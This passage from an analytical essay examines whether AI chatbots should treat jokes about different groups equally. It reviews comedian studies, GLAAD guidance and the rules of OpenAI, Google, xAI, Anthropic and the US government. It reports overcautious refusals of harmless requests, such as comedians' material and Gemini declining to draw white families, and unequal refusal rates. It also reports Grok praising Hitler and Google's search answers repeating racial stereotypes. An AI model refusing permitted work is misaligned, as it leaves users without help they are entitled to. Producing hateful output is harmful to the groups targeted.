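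That comparison is imperfect because one monologue was about a person and the other was from a person's perspective. But Mirowski and colleagues report that many participants had requests rejected when they asked for material from the perspective of someone of their own identity. Others couldn't get the model to discuss the subjects they joke about. One had to find ways around the terms "white supremacy" and "terrorist", and another said that the model was taking the gay language out of the material. The study had 20 volunteers and used models from 2023, so it can show that this happens but not how often. The audits of moderation filters suggest a similar problem with harmless text about minorities.

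The comedians object to the same kind of refusal that annoys conservatives. When a chatbot won't write a monologue about Asian women, a critic of "woke" AI sees favouritism, while an Asian woman who wants the monologue objects to being treated as a risky topic. Writing it would satisfy both.

Defenders of different protections for different groups can fairly answer that this objection applies only to crude protections, and that a better system would distinguish a slur from a comedian's routine. But this answer concedes a lot to supporters of one rule, because a system that can make that distinction is responding to what is said about a group and has less need to consider which group it is.

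*Build for Everyone* (2026), guidance for AI companies from the American LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, addresses the same problem. It argues that AI systems often can't distinguish hate speech from reclaimed slurs, humour or satire, and so suppress legitimate posts by LGBTQ people. It sums up its advice on moderation as "Moderate hate, not identity", and asks companies to keep up with new slurs without censoring LGBTQ expression and to leave the final decision on potential harm to trained people.

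Conservative outlets attacked the guidance that June. Benedict Segrest's (2026) article for the Daily Caller News Foundation was headlined *Promoters of homosexuality insist AI censor ‘homophobia’ but allow ‘gay’ expression*. A filter could block abuse of gay people and let them talk about themselves, and do the same for Christians, so the policy in the headline isn't necessarily a double standard. GLAAD's recommendation on moderation doesn't call for looser treatment of jokes about straight people. Critics do have some evidence, though, because the opening letter includes the line "Neutrality is no longer an option" and the recommendation lists only LGBTQ expression as speech that shouldn't be blocked. Separating abuse from expression also doesn't settle cases where one group's expression is about another group, such as a sermon against homosexuality.

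### Positions in between

One compromise is for models to refuse to write demeaning stereotypes about any group, including majorities. This keeps a single rule and still takes history into account, because stereotypes come from history. Models would probably refuse more requests about minorities, because people have invented more demeaning stereotypes about them. But it is hard to decide which stereotypes are demeaning. For example, "White people can't dance" is a stereotype, but many White people tell the joke themselves.

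Kim and colleagues want models to judge the whole situation. They say that a gay speaker's malicious request about straight people and a straight speaker's malicious request about gay people "should both be refused", and that models should not block friendly humour just because it mentions a group. But they explicitly reject identical treatment when a model judges what a joke's teller intended or how a listener will react, because the same remark can mean different things between different people. If the evidence is thin, they say the model should admit that it is unsure or ask for more context.

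These two standards are hard to separate. A model has to judge intent to decide whether a request is malicious, and if it is allowed to judge the intent of White and Black speakers differently, it can end up refusing them unequally again. Asking a question first would help, as long as the model asks speakers of every group equally often.

Current models may not be able to make this kind of judgement well. Wang and colleagues gave ten models multiple-choice questions, half of which called for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. One question was about which is more harmful, a joke that Africans buy food with loans or the same joke about Europeans, and the researchers counted the first as correct. GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on earlier fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these, where guessing scores 0.33. Prompts that encouraged models to notice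 differences made them better at spotting real ones, but also more likely to find differences where there were none. A wrong answer to the question about Africans could just reflect values that differ from the researchers', and Wang and colleagues accept that others may prefer different values.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers the more hopeful explanation that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. Making models identify the differences before deciding improved results on four benchmarks and ten models. This makes the joke test results more surprising, because GPT-4o often failed to distinguish between groups when a question called for it but distinguished sharply between them when asked for a joke.

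A third possibility is to let users choose. One of the comedians said that performers should be able to set the filters themselves, and another said that writers will discard bad material anyway. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that communities could agree on their own norms and train models on their members' feedback. Choice works well when the worry is offending the user, but it does little for third parties, because someone who wants to harass a colleague will choose the loosest setting.

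### One request and its reverse

Suppose one user asks for a joke in which a White comedian mocks a Black colleague for being lazy, and another asks for the same joke with the races reversed. Neither user gives any other information.

| Position | White comedian, Black target | Black comedian, White target |
|---|---|---|
| One permissive rule | Write it | Write it |
| One strict rule against mocking people | Refuse | Refuse |
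| Group-differential protection | Refuse | Write it |
| No demeaning stereotypes of any group | Refuse | Probably write it |
| Judge the context | Refuse if malicious, or ask | Refuse if malicious, or ask |
| Let users choose | Follow the user's setting | Follow the user's setting |

The same-rule view allows either of the first two rows because it requires only that the answers match. The stereotype rule gives different answers here because laziness is an old stereotype about Black people but not a familiar one about White people. If the joke were about dancing, the answer for White people might change, since being bad at dancing is a familiar stereotype about them.

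GPT-4o's behaviour in the joke test doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows, because it refused many jokes in both directions, though far more when the target was Black. When it turned down a White speaker's joke about a Black person, it refused outright 63% of the time. When it turned down a Black speaker's joke about a White person, it refused outright only 25% of the time and offered a substitute joke nearly half the time.

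Suppose the two comedians are a double act and want a scene in which each calls the other lazy. A model would write half of the scene under group-differential protection, none of it under the strict rule, and all of it under the permissive rule. But under the permissive rule it would also write the first joke for someone who wanted to taunt a Black colleague at work. A model that took the joke's purpose into account could help the double act, as long as it had some way of dealing with people who lie about their purpose.

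## The rules that companies and the US government have adopted

The big AI companies' published rules mostly apply equally to every group. None of the rules discussed below protects women more than men, or Muslims more than Christians. The tests still found large gaps in how models treat different groups, so the rules evidently leave much of the models' behavior unspecified.

### OpenAI

OpenAI responded to its critics in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), published on 16 February, less than three weeks after the New York Post's article about jokes. The company promised to reduce "both glaring and subtle biases" in ChatGPT's responses, and conceded that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it shouldn't and sometimes failed to refuse when it should. That left open whether OpenAI would fix the jokes by having ChatGPT start joking about women or stop joking about men.

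OpenAI also explained that its guidelines told human raters not to favour any political group, and it called any bias that still emerged a bug. It did not say the same about the sexes or religions. Its other remedy was to let users customise ChatGPT within limits, even to produce output that OpenAI strongly disagreed with.

A month later, OpenAI came closer to addressing the complaint about jokes. In the system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks, it warned that refusals can worsen unequal performance if a model refuses "to generate discriminatory content for one demographic group" but complies for another. "For" is ambiguous, but the passage is about content that demeans groups, so it probably means "about." If so, OpenAI considered the unequal treatment harmful in itself.

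OpenAI's main rulebook is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the first version, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI only asked models by default to "encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate". By October 2025, the Model Spec had a much more detailed rule that banned hateful content targeting protected groups, including "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes" (OpenAI, 2025). Users and developers could not switch this rule off.

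The rule on protected groups lists traits, such as race, religion and gender, and its examples include majorities as well as minorities. A model should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps. It should help write an advertisement for a flatmate but leave out "no white people". It should write the same advertisement with "no parents", because the Spec doesn't treat being a parent as a protected trait.

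A weaker rule against abusing individuals doesn't apply if the user asks for abuse. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and the model should mock his height and hairline. It could presumably also mock a short woman's height if she asked, but it couldn't insult either of them for their sex.

Under these rules, ChatGPT should write a harmless pun about men and the same pun about women, and refuse to call either sex stupid. Most jokes about the sexes fall somewhere in between, such as a joke that men never ask for directions. The rule doesn't define "demeans", so a model has to decide whether such a joke is demeaning, and it could be stricter about women than about men without clearly violating the rule's wording.

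A separate rule on fairness does not close this gap. It requires models to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". Its example is a proof that must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. But the two sides disagree about whether a joke about men and a joke about women are similar situations. Someone who thinks jokes about women do more harm can accept the fairness rule and still treat the two differently.

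The hate rule allows a model to depict hateful content for critical, analytical or educational purposes, but it doesn't mention comedy or make an exception for people who mock their own group. In its rule on illegal activity, OpenAI tells models never to decide whether to refuse by asking what the user intends. If that applies to jokes too, it rules out the suggestion by Kim and colleagues that models ask for context when they are unsure.

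On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the red lines unchanged, so the ban on hateful content has probably survived in substance. But he also noticed that OpenAI had removed "kindness", which takes away one reason to refuse a mild joke.

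Another change could lead the model to treat jokes about different groups less equally. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that new sections of the Spec cover how the model should follow social norms. In many places people accept jokes about men more readily than jokes about women, and a model that followed this norm would do the same. Constantin also reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

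OpenAI's large fairness study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), tested whether ChatGPT's responses change with the user's name, not whether it treats jokes and negative content about different groups equally. Researchers kept each request the same and changed the name, for example from John to Amanda. GPT-4o then checked the differences between the responses for harmful stereotypes. It found them in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas for older models. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes, but less often about racial ones.

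The study measures whether ChatGPT treats users named John and Amanda differently. Suppose both ask for a joke about women and get a refusal, then both ask for a joke about men and get one. The study would record no difference between the two users, so it would miss the unequal treatment of jokes that critics complained about. Detecting that would require a test that changes the group being joked about.

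### Google

Google's best-known failure came in February 2024, when users asked its Gemini chatbot for images of American Founding Fathers, popes, Vikings and German soldiers from 1943, and got people of various races, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Users also reported that Gemini declined to draw a white family or a white couple, sometimes with a warning about stereotypes, but drew Black families on request. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

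The historical errors probably came from an attempt to fix another bias. Image generators learn from pictures on the web, so a request for "a doctor" or "a chief executive" tends to produce a white man. Developers can correct for this by steering the generator towards a mix of people. OpenAI announced such a technique for DALL-E 2 in 2022, and applied it when a user described a person, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or sex. But a system that checks only whether the user named a race would also apply the correction to "a German soldier in 1943", where the date and country largely imply the soldier's race.

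Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, gave much the same explanation in a blog post on 23 February. He wrote that the company's tuning to show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused harmless requests. He said that users who asked for a Black teacher or a white veterinarian with a dog should get what they asked for, which is the same-rule view, at least for pictures. Google began restoring images of people that August.

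Raghavan's explanation accounts for the images of Vikings better than for the refusals to draw white families. A model that is too cautious about race in general should also refuse to draw Black families. If the users' reports were representative, Gemini was more likely to refuse prompts that included the word "white", and Google didn't explain why.

Google's guidelines for the Gemini app rule out statements that dehumanise people, or call for discrimination against them, because of a legally protected characteristic. This rule applies equally to men and women. The guidelines set no specific standard for ordinary jokes about either sex, which implies that Gemini may write them unless they are vicious enough to count as dehumanising.

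Two years later Google faced the opposite accusation. On 20 August 2026, Tangermann and Christian (2026) reported in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* that AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results, gave alarming advice to people who said they were alone with members of certain groups. A Reddit user had noticed this first. When the reporters typed "I'm alone with an African", they got advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about people from India and several other countries.

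The answer about Africans did include the caveat that being alone with someone is a concern only if you feel threatened. The words "I'm alone with" may have made the system treat the search as a call for help, regardless of which group was named. Repeating the search several times for each of dozens of nationalities would show how much the group mattered. But even if crude word association caused the answer, a system that responds to a mention of an African with advice about calling the police is repeating a very old stereotype.

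A single bias at Google doesn't easily explain both episodes. In 2024 the company corrected for stereotypes where it shouldn't have, and in 2026 another of its products apparently repeated a stereotype. Both could happen at a company whose policy was to treat everyone alike.

### xAI

In April 2023 Elon Musk told Fox News that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking" system, because he thought OpenAI was teaching its models to be politically correct. His company xAI released the chatbot Grok that November and advertised that it would answer "spicy" questions that other systems rejected. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026.

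xAI has published Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, since May 2025. It started doing so after Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, which the company blamed on an unauthorised change. In early July 2025 the published instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism. xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction.

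The company apologised on 12 July and blamed a change to the code around the model, which had exposed Grok to older instructions for about 16 hours. The instructions were not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it echoed extremist users. If that explanation is correct, it shows a risk of applying a single permissive rule to every group. None of the instructions mentioned Jews, but when developers tell a model to be offensive without saying about whom, it will draw on what people have already written, and people have written far more abuse about some groups than others.

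So giving every group identical permission doesn't necessarily produce identical treatment. This doesn't refute the same-rule view, because its supporters can say that the instruction should have been to write jokes about anyone but never hateful claims.

In late 2025, xAI's published instructions for Grok placed no restrictions on offensive content unless other instructions imposed them. On its face, this permits the same crude jokes about men and women. Grok 4 treated men and women almost equally in the joke test, but it showed a clear gap between Black and White people. The instructions don't explain that gap, so it probably comes from training.

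### Anthropic

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has the most direct rule about jokes. In system prompts published in late 2025, it told Claude to be wary of humour or creative writing based on stereotypes, including stereotypes of majority groups. This is close to the compromise of avoiding demeaning stereotypes about everyone. The rule addresses the 2023 complaint about jokes in nearly the same words.

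Under this rule, Claude should hesitate equally over a joke that women can't drive and a joke that men can't cook. But "wary" is weaker than a ban, and the instruction doesn't distinguish between affectionate and degrading stereotypes. It also doesn't cover a joke that fits a stereotype about only one of the two groups, like the one about the lazy colleague.

Anthropic's longer statement of Claude's values, which it calls a constitution and published in January 2026, leaves such cases to judgement. It asks Claude to weigh, among other things, fairness and equality, which support treating the two jokes alike, and the safety of vulnerable groups, which can support treating them differently. It doesn't rank these values. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. A model that relies on judgement can more easily spot the problem with the lazy colleague,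 but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it has broken a rule.

The Claude model in the joke test is older than both documents, so its results don't show whether the new instructions work. Anthropic has published a test of even-handedness that pairs requests from the political left and right. A similar test could easily pair requests about men and women.

### The US government

President Donald Trump turned the complaint about "woke" chatbots into federal policy on 23 July 2025, when he signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order covers the large language models that federal agencies buy, not those that companies offer the public, although a company may well prefer to train one model for both markets.

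The order sets two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids models to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into responses unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

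The order gives three examples alongside the principles. One model, clearly Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. A third refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The last example is a swap test, and the order presents the unequal treatment as proof of bias.

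The order's second principle may require the same rule for jokes about every group, because the order includes discrimination by race or sex in its definition of DEI in AI. If celebrating only some races is biased, mocking only some presumably is too. The first principle doesn't apply, because a joke isn't a request for facts.

But the order has two large gaps. It prohibits only judgements that developers build in intentionally, and many of the differences in how models joke about each group may come from how models generalise. It also allows intentional judgements that users can readily see. A company could argue that it had complied if it openly stated "our model is more careful with jokes about groups that face more discrimination", or if its model refused jokes about every group. The order fits the same-rule view better than any other, but doesn't require it.

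The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued guidance on 11 December 2025. It told agencies to write the two principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. At a minimum, agencies must collect a vendor's acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's features and limits, instructions for users and a way for users to report bad responses. They can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. A vendor may therefore have to disclose the results of a swap test, but the guidance sets no maximum gap between groups.

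In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed a stricter contract clause. The clause would repeat the neutrality principle and also bar a system from refusing to produce outputs because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Read literally, this would go well beyond equal treatment, because an official who asked for a demeaning joke about women or men would be entitled to it. The drafters were more likely thinking of refusals in government work than of jokes.

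The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, objected that the order would push companies to abandon efforts to reduce bias, which would make their models less accurate. Critics also point out that the order is about neutrality but names only one dogma, which the president's opponents hold. A model that mocked Muslims but not Christians would violate the spirit of the order as much as one that did the opposite, but none of the order's examples is of the first kind.

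Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that the order is fairly light. In his view it doesn't prohibit an ideological agenda or dictate any particular response, and developers need only disclose deliberate steering. That is a fair reading of the text, but under the order, contracts should also make vendors pay the cost of shutting down a system if the government cancels over a violation. A vendor that doesn't know how an official will interpret "neutral" therefore has a reason to do more than the text requires, and may find it safest to refuse jokes about any group.
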